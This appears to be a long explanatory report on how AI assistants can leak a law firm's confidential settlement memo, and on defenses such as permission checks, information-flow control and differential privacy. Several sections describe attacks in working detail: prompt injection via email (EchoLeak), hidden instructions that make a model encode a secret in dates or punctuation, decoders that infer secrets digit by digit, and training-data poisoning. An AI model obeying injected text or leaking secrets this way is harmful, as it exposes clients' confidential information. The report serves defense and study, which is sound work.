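An ordinary programming error can show one customer another customer's text. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the requested data stayed in the connection, and the next user of that connection could receive it.

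The first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time. If a lawyer had started a conversation by pasting in a memo, the other person might have seen the memo. OpenAI also said that the fault might have exposed payment information for 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

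A flaw in Meta AI in 2025 also exposed data directly, by letting people view other users' prompts. Separate KV caches wouldn't have prevented either incident, because both faults were in the software around the model. A customer can't easily test for such errors in advance. The 2023 fault, for example, appeared only when a cancelled request and another user's request happened to share a connection.

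A firm can pay for servers that no other customer uses, which removes most opportunities for a mix-up, provided that the databases and login systems are separate too. It can also require the provider to report any incident promptly. Zero data retention limits what a fault can expose after the reply is sent, but a fault could still expose the memo while the server is processing it.

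## Checking for leaks from a shared context

A firm's own assistant can show the settlement memo to the wrong person even if the firm rents a server that no other customer uses, with its own cache. Law firms are especially exposed to this risk because they often act for clients whose interests conflict. Suppose the firm defending the lawsuit also advises the plaintiff on an unrelated bank loan, with both clients' consent. The firm separates the two teams with an ethical wall, a set of measures that keeps lawyers on one matter away from information about another. But the firm's assistant can search both teams' files.

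### How the memo crosses an ethical wall

A lawyer on the loan team asks the assistant to list the money the plaintiff expects to receive next year. The software searches the firm's files for text with a similar meaning, and the settlement memo ranks high because it names the plaintiff and discusses a payment. The draft, which the plaintiff will read, may then include a settlement of up to $4,137,000, even though nobody has attacked the system.

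Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, trace this failure to retrieval systems ranking documents by relevance rather than by whether the person asking may see them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a search by meaning returned forbidden items in 43.9 percent of 164 test attempts.

The risk is greater when the assistant is an agent, which takes several steps on its own. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, gives the example of an agent that reviews one contract by pulling 50 documents, some of which the supervising lawyer may have no right to see. Intapp, which sells software for managing ethical walls, describes a firm that has set up a wall in its practice management system but not in its document store. An agent that searches both will find the restricted file in the document store. Both companies have a commercial interest in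 this concern, but one incomplete list of permissions is enough to cause the failure they describe.

Memory features are a second way for confidential information to leak. If several people share an assistant's saved memories, its answers to one person can draw on another's work even when nobody retrieves a document. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose assistant records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared "playbook," then reveals that scientist's unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group is doing. A law firm's assistant might similarly record that a client's first offer is usually half the most it will pay.

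Shared memory is hard to give up because it is useful. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that worked for several users. Agents with no memory supplied 58.9 percent of the necessary information, while those with both private memories and a shared store supplied 65.5 percent. But the rate at which information became visible to the wrong party was 36.5 percent with the shared store, compared with 11.0 percent with no memory and 10.1 percent with private memories alone. The workspace that allied firms share has the same weakness if its assistant keeps one memory for everyone.

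An agent that writes to outsiders can leak the memo even if the agent's only user is a lawyer allowed to read it. If the defense lawyer asks the agent to email the plaintiff's lawyer about trial dates, the memo may be in the context because it mentions the trial, and the agent could reveal its contents to the plaintiff's lawyer, who isn't allowed to read it.

### Information in the wrong setting

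The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow only as the norms of its original setting allow. Those norms depend on who sends and receives the information, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and the conditions on which the sender shares it. Sharing the same fact can therefore be proper in one message and a violation in another. The lawyer may tell the client the ceiling, and the client may tell its insurer in confidence, but neither may let the plaintiff learn it.

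*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to assistants with memory. An assistant may hold information legitimately and still do harm by carrying it into another setting. The assistant therefore has to know who may receive the memo and for what purpose, not just that it is marked "confidential."

Four studies tested whether models reveal private information from their context. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) asked models directly for something a user had mentioned earlier. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) had models write messages on a user's behalf and counted details that the recipient should not have received. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) and *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) asked models for text unrelated to a secret in their context, then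 tried to infer the secret from that text.

| Study | Secret in the context | Request | How the researchers detected a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivDrift* | A phone number, email address, social security number or card number | Tell me the secret | The reply contained it | 38.7–54.6% of conversations, across three models |
| *CIMemories* | About 147 facts about an invented person | Write to a landlord, employer or other recipient | The message stated a fact it should have left out | 14.8–69.1% of facts at least once, across eight models |
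| Fairoze and colleagues | A random number of up to eight digits | Mostly lists of random numbers | A trained program guessed the secret from the replies | Up to 82% of four-digit secrets |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | A four-digit PIN | Lists of random even numbers | A calculation with the model's weights identified the PIN | 24 of 50 PINs |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which kind of leak is most common. In *PrivDrift*, the request came in the same conversation as the secret, so a model had little reason to suspect that someone else was now typing. Repeating a user's own phone number on request may be good service. The large difference between types of secret is more useful. The models revealed email addresses in 57 to 81 percent of replies, but social security numbers in at most 6 percent. They seem to protect information that looks sensitive, so they may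 not protect a settlement ceiling, which looks like any other amount of money.

*CIMemories* tests a situation closer to that of an agent writing to outsiders. Each invented person had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 judge which facts each task required and which should be left out, from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy. They kept only the judgments on which all three viewpoints agreed. The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. In one case, a message to a company's benefits office about a divorce included the court's case number.

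GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 percent of the facts about a person after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure rose to 25.1 percent, because the model leaked different facts on different attempts. A firm therefore learns little from testing a sensitive request once and finding no leak.

Those were 2025 models, and better training can help. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept leaks on the same benchmark below 5 percent in a small model, compared with about 26 percent without it. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it share private memories where they don't belong, so a firm can't assume that a new version of its assistant will protect confidential information as well as the old one.

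### Secrets recovered from harmless answers

A model can reveal a secret without stating it. Fairoze and colleagues studied this with an inference game. They put a secret in a model's context and told the model never to reveal it. An attacker then sent ordinary requests and guessed the secret from the replies, seeing only the text that any customer would see.

In the simplest version, the attacker wants the answer to a yes-or-no question about the secret. The best guess is the answer b that maximizes

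P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b),

where each p is a request and each r is the reply. In other words, the attacker picks the answer that makes the replies most probable. For numbers, the researchers treated each digit as a question with ten possible answers.

The attacker learns these probabilities by practicing on the public version of the same model. The researchers gave that version thousands of invented secrets, collected its replies and trained a smaller language model, the decoder, to predict each secret from the replies. They then tested the decoder on secrets they had held back from its training.

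They attacked eight proprietary models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and its smaller nano version, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. None of the 160 direct requests for the secret, which included demands to ignore all previous instructions, revealed anything.

The decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from how Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to harmless requests. Four-digit secrets are as hard to guess as the settlement ceiling, and the decoders recovered 82 percent of them exactly from Opus and 44 percent from Gemini Pro. They detected no leak from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at that length. These results use the requests and decoder that worked best against each model.

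The most successful attack on Opus worked one digit at a time. The attacker asked for 100 random four-digit numbers, used the reply to guess the first digit, then asked for 100 numbers starting with that digit, and so on. This raised exact recovery from 44 to 82 percent for Opus, but it worked worse than a fixed request on Gemini Pro. Preparing the decoder for the attack on Opus took 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. An attacker pays that once and can then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model.

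The first digit, which in the settlement ceiling is the number of millions, leaked most easily. Even with eight-digit secrets, the best attack on Gemini Pro always got that digit right.

Recipes, stories and other open-ended text revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. Fairoze and colleagues then tried 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, with a one-digit secret in the context. Removing every digit from the replies did not stop the leak. A decoder using only the remaining text identified Opus's secret 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

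They also tested whether an email could reveal which memories a model had in its context. Their decoder flagged as present 63.8 percent of the memories that were in the context and about 32 percent of those that were not. From one email, it detected that the user had read two books about adoption, though the email never mentioned them. The evidence is weak because the test covered only one invented person and false alarms were frequent. Still, an opponent might use such an attack to find out whether a settlement memo exists.

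### How avoiding a number reveals it

The researchers' explanation is suppression. A model told to protect a number avoids producing it, even in a list of random numbers, and an attacker can notice the gap. They measure suppression as

1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ,

where P(secret) is how often the protected value appears among the N-digit numbers the model produces. A result of 0 means the model produces the secret as often as chance would, and 1 means it never does. If a four-digit secret appears once in 40,000 numbers instead of once in 10,000, suppression is 0.75.

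Suppose the ceiling is 4,137 thousand and the attacker already knows that it begins with 413, which leaves ten possible numbers. In a list of 100 truly random choices among them, the chance that 4137 would never appear is about one in 38,000, so its absence would reveal the ceiling. It is harder to explain how the attacker finds the first digit this way, because a list of 100 four-digit numbers leaves out almost every number anyway. The model must also be distorting its output more broadly, for example by avoiding other numbers that start with 4.

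Several results support the explanation. When the context held other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the protected one. Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secrets more also tended to leak more, although this mostly reflects the difference between models that leaked and models that didn't. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets slightly more than Opus but leaked less.

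The wording of the instruction also mattered. Surprisingly, with a two-digit secret, the decoder got 64 percent of Opus's digits right under a long, formal confidentiality policy but did worse than guessing under the instruction "Keep it private." The researchers had trained the decoder on a different instruction, so a decoder trained on this one might do better, but they also measured almost no suppression under the casual wording. Gemini Pro leaked heavily regardless of the wording.

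Fairoze and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the leak itself. The evidence on capability includes a correlation between leakage and a public ranking, which loses statistical significance if either of two models is removed, and one open model that leaked more after training to follow instructions.

The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The instructions must also name the value to protect. An opponent could guess that the ceiling is in the millions. But a firm is more likely to ask the assistant for discretion about clients in general than to single out this figure, and a general request gives the model no specific value to suppress. A firm should avoid adding a warning that names the ceiling.

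A realistic context also makes the attack harder. In a separate test, a weaker version of the attack recovered a plainly stated four-digit secret 1.4 percent of the time from Opus and 2.3 percent from Gemini Pro. When the secret was one line in a personal file full of other numbers, the rates fell to 0.3 and 1.2 percent. Those rates are far above the 0.01 percent expected by chance, but too low for an opponent to rely on. Nobody has yet tried the attack on a figure in a legal memo.

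### Attackers who have the weights

Bhardwaj and colleagues needed no practice phase because their attacker had the model's weights. They put a PIN in the context of Qwen3-8B, an openly published model with 8 billion weights, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. The attacker then scored each candidate PIN by inserting it into the same instructions and calculating how probable the observed list would be. It ranked the candidates by their total scores across about 20 lists.

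The researchers first discarded every list containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it by one digit. The true PIN still ranked first for 24 of 50 secrets and in the top five for 36. The attack was much weaker on two other models, identifying one of six PINs on one and none of six on the other.

Stricter instructions reduced this leak. Accuracy at picking the right condition out of five from one list fell from 79.2 percent to 60.0 percent when the model was told not to let the password affect its numbers, and to 44.0 percent when the instructions warned of an audit for leaks. Guessing would give 20 percent. These instructions told the model not to let the secret influence its output, while the formal policy mainly forbade revealing it. That difference may explain why stricter wording reduced leakage here, although emphatic wording was found to increase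 it elsewhere. A firm can't know which wording will help without testing its own model.

As in the cache attacks, the attacker also needs to know the text around the secret, at least approximately. A colleague on the other side of an information barrier who knows the firm's memo template would have a better chance than an outsider.

### Instructions hidden in a document

An attacker can also make the model follow hostile instructions by hiding them in content the assistant will read, as in the support-ticket attack on a coding assistant. This is called prompt injection, and it works because the model receives its user's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts it should follow.

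*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could exploit it by sending one email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, so a filter for hostile prompts let the email through. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The program displaying the answer loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

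Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it by May, before the public announcement. The case proves that the technique worked on a widely used product, but Microsoft knows of no attack on a customer. A related flaw in ChatGPT's research feature sent data from OpenAI's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a customer watching its own network could therefore have missed the theft.

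Even a careful human reader can miss a leak. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical email that asks to schedule a meeting and hides an instruction to suggest a date matching a project's revenue in millions. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a reply proposing May 7. The user sees nothing wrong and sends it.

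Fairoze and colleagues tested a similar trick on personal assistants whose files contained a social security number. They had the model use as many exclamation marks as the number's first digit, then do the same for the other eight. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini Pro, though neither model revealed the number when asked for it. Gemini never wrote out the number while working on its reply, but Opus usually did, which a filter could catch if it sees that text.

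### Defenses that do not depend on the model

The table compares five defenses by whether they still work when the model makes a mistake or obeys an attacker.

| Defense | Does it rely on the model's behavior? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to keep quiet | Yes | It may include the secret anyway, follow a hostile instruction or reveal the secret by avoiding it |
| Filtering the output | Partly, because the filter must recognize whatever the model writes | The secret may be in code or in the style of the answer |
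| Checking permissions before retrieval | No | The permissions may be wrong or incomplete |
| Tracking where data may flow | No, if ordinary software enforces the rules | The rules may block too much useful work |
| Leaving the secret out | No | Other text in the context may imply it |

Telling a model to be discreet takes little effort, but it can make answers less useful. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it shared less of what it should have withheld, but also less of the information each task needed.

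Checking permissions before retrieval is the most practical way to protect the wall. The software removes every document the user may not see before the model receives anything, so a hostile instruction can't extract those documents. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, these checks eliminated leaks between customers and barely slowed the system. Harvey now copies a firm's existing walls from Intapp into its own product and blocks access when it can't confirm that a user has permission, which is the default a firm should want.

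Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue that when an assistant drafts an email, the software should check each recipient's permissions as well as the user's. When the defense lawyer writes to the plaintiff's lawyer, the memo would stay out of the context unless the defense lawyer expressly allowed it. Leaving it out does little harm to an email about trial dates. For a settlement offer, the lawyer can decide on the amount and give the assistant only that figure.

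The same principle applies to a model the firm has fine-tuned on its own files. Bhatt and colleagues would let someone use the model only if that person may read every document in its training data. Under that rule, neither team could use a model trained on files from both sides of the wall.

Permission checks don't prevent a leak if someone who is allowed to read a confidential memo saves a summary of it in an open folder. Data-flow tracking addresses this by labeling each piece of information with who may receive it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system in which anything the model writes inherits the restrictions on everything in its context. Before the agent sends an email, ordinary software checks the recipient against the email's label.

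Limiting an answer to people who may see everything in the context is safe but can be too strict. Suppose only the defense team and its client may see the memo, and only the loan team and the plaintiff may see the loan file. If both documents enter one context, nobody may receive the answer, even if it is about the weather. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this label explosion and considers precise tracking through a language model an unsolved problem. It recommends using tracking in addition to strict access limits.

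*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a less rigid system. It records who may receive each confidential item, tracks which items the agent has read, and checks outgoing text for copies of those items, paraphrases, and coded references. This should allow more harmless messages through, but it again depends on recognizing a leak, and it might miss one such as a date that stands for a sum of money.

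Leaving the secret out works against every attack described here. A lawyer who wants a shorter memo can replace $4,137,000 with "[ceiling]" and put the figure back afterwards. The lawyer also has to remove hints, such as a sentence describing the ceiling as just over half of an $8 million demand. If the assistant has to reason about the amount, this won't work, and the lawyer should use a conversation that nobody else can see, with memory turned off.

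### Testing the firm's own wall

A firm can test its wall with a decoy, as in the test of a trained model. It puts an invented settlement memo on one side of the wall and has someone on the other side ask ordinary questions that the memo would help to answer. That person asks each question several times, since the assistant can leak the memo's contents on one try and not on another.

The tester should read both the answers and the list of documents that entered the context. If the invented memo is on that list, the wall has failed, even if no answer mentions the figure. The test should cover every system the assistant can search, its saved memories, and drafts addressed to outsiders. The firm should repeat the test when the provider changes the model or the firm connects a new source of documents.

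Someone who is allowed to see the memo should ask the same questions, because a search that doesn't return the memo may simply have missed it. In the shared-memory test where searches returned so many forbidden items, they also missed 14.3 percent of the items the user was allowed to see.

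## Limiting what training can reveal

Once a provider has trained a model on the settlement memo, anyone who can question the model may learn something about the memo, even if the firm's wall bars them from reading it. The provider can limit this risk before, during or after training. The table lists five methods, starting with the one that offers the strongest guarantee.

| Method | What the provider can promise | How someone can check |
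|---|---|---|
| Excluding the memo | No model learns anything from that copy | Inspect the provider's training records |
| Differential privacy | A stated limit on what a model reveals about one record | Check the numbers, the definition of a record and the code |
| Removing duplicates | Fewer copies, but no limit on what the last one reveals | Search the training data for the memo's wording |
| Removing identifiers | No names, but no limit on other clues | Ask someone to identify the client from the cleaned text |
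| Unlearning | Usually only an attempt to make the model forget | Compare the model with one retrained without the memo |

### Excluding the memo

A model can't memorize a memo it never trains on, so if an AI provider keeps its promise not to train on a memo, the provider's copy can't leak through training. Opting out is also getting easier for ordinary users. Google will let people refuse AI training without losing their Search history, according to *Google Will Let You Opt Out of AI Training* (Jungco, 2026).

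The promise should cover every model the provider trains. Companies often train a small model on the output of a larger one, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that memorized text could pass from the larger model to the smaller one, although nobody had formally analyzed this at the time. The promise covers only the copy the lawyer supplied, not one that a manager at the co-defendant pastes into a consumer account.

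A customer can hardly check from outside whether its documents were kept out of training, because membership inference is too unreliable to show that a memo was never in the training data. The customer has to rely on the contract, or on an auditor who can inspect the provider's records.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation, such as training, reveals. Suppose a provider could train a model either on a dataset that includes the memo or on the same dataset with the memo blanked out. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires each possible model to be about as likely with one dataset as with the other.

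Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller epsilon (ε) means a stronger guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that exceed the limit set by ε.

The inequality must hold whatever the other records contain, even if an attacker wrote them. It must also still hold after any later analysis of the model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states this as the post-processing rule, under which a calculation that uses only the result, not the original data, can't weaken the guarantee. An attacker can therefore ask the model any number of questions, or download its weights, without exceeding the limit.

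The guarantee does not stop a model from inferring a secret from other people's data. If similar lawsuits usually settle for about $4 million, the model may suggest that figure whether or not it trained on the memo.

### Working out the limit for the memo

Suppose δ is zero and an opponent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the memo was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. If the original probability is p, the new one is at most

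p × e^ε / (1 − p + p × e^ε).

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so the probability can rise from 1 percent to at most about 6.9 percent.

A similar limit applies to guessing the settlement ceiling. An opponent who knows the rest of the memo and considers all 10,000 figures equally likely has one chance in 10,000 of guessing right. With access to the model, the chance is at most e^ε/10,000, or about 0.07 percent when ε is 2.

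The protection weakens quickly if the secret appears in several records, because the basic rule multiplies ε by the number of records. The table assumes a guarantee of ε = 2 for each record.

| Records containing the secret | Total ε | Highest probability that the memo was in the data, starting from 1% | Highest chance of guessing the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 35.5% | 0.55% |
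| 3 | 6 | 80.3% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% | No limit |

These are upper limits, not predictions. With five records, the opponent may still learn nothing, but the guarantee no longer rules out a correct guess.

A client therefore needs to know what the provider counts as one record. If a record is a fixed-length sequence of text, a long memo may fill three. If a record is a document, the memo is one record, but five drafts of it are five. If a record is all of one user's text, the guarantee covers all five drafts when one lawyer typed them. But if the lawyer, a colleague and the client's chief executive each paste the memo into their own accounts, it appears in three records.

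A guarantee for the whole client would cover all these copies, though the provider would need to know which accounts hold that client's secrets. It could treat a law firm's business account as one record, but that would miss the chief executive's personal account.

### How DP-SGD works

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors on that batch. The program then adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch.

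DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. It then clips them, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. Without clipping, an unusual memo could pull the weights much harder than ordinary text does. The program adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise and divides by the batch size B. The gradient it uses to change the weights is

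(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C for each weight, and the provider chooses σ, the noise multiplier. Blanking out one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise helps to hide that change.

Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so an accounting program calculates the total privacy loss over the whole run and reports it as ε for a chosen δ. The calculation also takes into account that the training program picks each batch at random, so an attacker doesn't know which steps used the memo.

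A mistake in any of these steps can invalidate the guarantee. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) partly to warn of such pitfalls, which it calls privacy hazards. Auditors can look for mistakes by running the procedure many times on two datasets that differ in one record and checking whether the results differ by more than the guarantee allows. A test described in Ribero's *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (2026) caught one faulty procedure with a few thousand samples, where an earlier tool needed millions. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the guarantee holds, so auditors also have to check the mathematics and the code.

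### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The noise multiplier was 0.61, so in each step the noise was smaller than the largest change a single example could cause. The guarantee depends heavily on choosing the batches at random. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence was used in only about four of the 100,000 steps.

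The guarantee protects individual sequences, which may be only parts of documents. The training program could cut one document into several sequences, and it sampled some documents up to seven times. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate records. By the basic rule, a sequence that appeared seven times has a total ε of 14, which would put almost no limit on what an attacker could learn. However, most of the source datasets supplied each document fewer than three times.

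In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one sequence. That is a fair informal summary, but ε = 2 still allows some results to be seven times as likely with the sequence as without it. Sinha and McKenna add that the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences, and that protecting each user, rather than each sequence, would be better where the data clearly belong to particular users. Conversations with an assistant are an obvious example.

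To test for memorization, the researchers took about 1 million samples of training text and gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each. It never produced the next 50 tokens, even when the test allowed small differences. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorization. The test checked only for long passages and could have missed a partial leak of something as short as a settlement figure, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence that such a figure is protected.

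The guarantee reduced the model's abilities considerably. VaultGemma scored 11 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 percent for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019, scored 6 percent. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39 percent, below GPT-2's 48 percent. Privacy isn't the only cause of the gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 design and training method. Sinha and McKenna compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

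No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) still used it to study private pretraining, and found that it produced more false statements than ordinary Gemma models. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on previously unseen Wikipedia articles about AI products. They then had it generate articles on the same topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

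The share was 32.9 percent before any fine-tuning, 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. With ε = 8, then, the model had apparently learned almost nothing about these topics. A client would welcome that result for a private memo, but a provider would not, because it trains on conversations in order to learn from them. The private models also often made something up in place of what they had failed to learn.

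### Training on what users type

Google's Gboard, a keyboard app for phones, is the closest example of a product that trains on users' private text with a stated privacy guarantee. Google has trained the app's language models, which predict the next word and suggest corrections, with formal differential privacy since 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

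Until recently, outsiders had no way to verify the guarantee. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a new system, already in use for Gboard, that lets outsiders check more of it. Phones encrypt the training data before uploading it. Only approved programs can process the data, and they run inside hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. Public logs show which programs Google has approved. The new system also trains more accurate models with a smaller ε than the old one.

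A keyboard model has a much simpler job than an assistant. No major provider of a general assistant appears to have published an ε for the models it trains on conversations, possibly because differentially private training would make them less capable, as it did with VaultGemma.

A lawyer who sees "differential privacy" in a provider's policy should check what it applies to. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that applies it to statistics about how people use AI features. In an example from slides published by USENIX, a language model sorts transcripts into topics such as "business meeting," and analysts see only noisy counts. The slides give an ε of 1 for each user when the system discovers topic labels. That guarantee would not cover a model trained on the same transcripts.

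Even a guarantee about training may cover only one stage. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not protect text a model memorized in pretraining. If a provider used conversations in both stages, the client would need a guarantee that covered both.

### An attack that appears to defeat the guarantee

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) claims that an attack recovered a secret despite DP-SGD. The attack makes a model memorize a secret that the attacker has never seen. In one example, the training data include the sentence "SSN number for Alice is 109387344." The attacker adds about 100 records with the same opening but random wrong numbers.

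Loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so more probable text has a lower loss. The attacker puts a chosen string of tokens before each planted sentence so that ordinary training on it makes the wrong numbers less probable after the normal opening. Training on the victim's record makes the true number more probable, so it ends up with a much lower loss than the wrong numbers.

Without differential privacy, the attack worked very well even though the attacker could only add training data. The researchers targeted 100 secrets in each of nine models with up to 13 billion weights. Before the attack, no model gave more than 15 percent of its secrets a probability above 0.1. Afterwards, 92 to 100 percent of the secrets exceeded that probability.

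An opposing lawyer could try something similar by filling consumer accounts with conversations that state wrong settlement ceilings for the client. This would work only if the provider trained on both the planted conversations and the real memo. The lawyer would also need a model similar to the provider's to design the planted text, and would have to plant the right number of conversations. In one test, 50 planted records had little effect, and 500 or more worked less well than 100.

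DP-SGD stopped the poisoned model from stating the secret when asked. The researchers then tried a less direct method that uses the model's loss on chosen text. For each candidate number, they compared its loss with the average loss of similar numbers, calculating

(average loss of neighbors − loss of candidate) / loss of candidate.

A memorized number should have a high score because the model assigns it a much higher probability than its neighbors. The table shows where the true number ranked. In this experiment, the attacker could alter the training process as well as add data.

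| Noise multiplier | ε | Model's loss on other text | Rank of the true secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | 51–100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | 51–100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 6–50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 2–5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 1 |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, which means there was no guarantee. The program was still running DP-SGD, but with almost no noise, so the results don't contradict the theorem. Neither planted records nor, by the post-processing rule, any way of questioning the model can get around a real guarantee.

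The results with a finite ε are weak evidence of a leak. An ε of 100 or 500 per record guarantees almost no privacy. When ε was 10, the true number scored below the average of the other candidates, so it probably ranked in the top 100 only because the list was short. The test also covered only one secret and one model, GPT-2 Small.

Al Mamun and colleagues are right that a provider can't protect secrets merely by using DP-SGD. They also argue that enough noise to stop the attack makes a model useless, and in their experiment the loss rose from 0.71 to 4.81. VaultGemma shows that a model can remain somewhat useful with ε = 2, but Google used very large batches, which make the noise small compared with the combined gradient. In their other experiments, Al Mamun and colleagues used batches of 64 examples for GPT-2 Small.

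### Removing duplicates and identifiers

Xiong and colleagues describe a study that adds to Kandpal and colleagues' evidence that removing duplicates limits memorization. Models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without exact and near duplicates. This reduction is useful, but it is an average over many texts and doesn't limit how much of a particular memo a model could reproduce. The filter may also miss reworded drafts.

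Removing duplicates also makes differential privacy more useful. If the provider reduces five copies of the memo to one before training, the total ε in the earlier example falls from 10 to 2.

Removing identifiers from a memo can break the link between a settlement ceiling and the client, unless other facts in the memo identify the lawsuit. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies to argue that simple anonymization protects too little. If the provider allows it, a firm could test the provider's filter on an invented memo and see whether someone who knows the fictional dispute can pick out the cleaned version.

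A provider can also look for risky examples that its filters missed. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score that it can calculate during ordinary training. At each step, the score for an example with gradient g is

gᵀS⁻¹g,

where S is a matrix that summarizes the gradients of the other examples. The score is high if the example pulls the weights in a direction that few others do, as a memo with unusual facts might. A famous date gets a low score because many other texts teach the model the same thing.

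The higher an example's total score over all steps, the higher the upper limit on how much anyone can learn from the finished model about whether that example was in the training data. The score doesn't depend on any particular attack, and in the researchers' tests it strongly predicted which texts an attacker could extract. To save computation, though, the practical version compares each example only with others in its batch. Measuring the risk reduces it only if the provider removes the high-scoring examples and trains again.

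### Unlearning a memo after training

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Retraining from scratch without that data is certain to work, but it is very expensive for a large model. Most methods instead adjust the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining.

It is hard to tell whether methods for removing data's influence from a trained model succeed. The usual test compares the adjusted model with one retrained without the data, and counts any detectable difference as a failure. Ribero points out that two properly retrained models can also differ, for example because they were trained with different batch sizes. She and her colleagues instead tested whether the adjusted model was closer to the retrained model or to the original.

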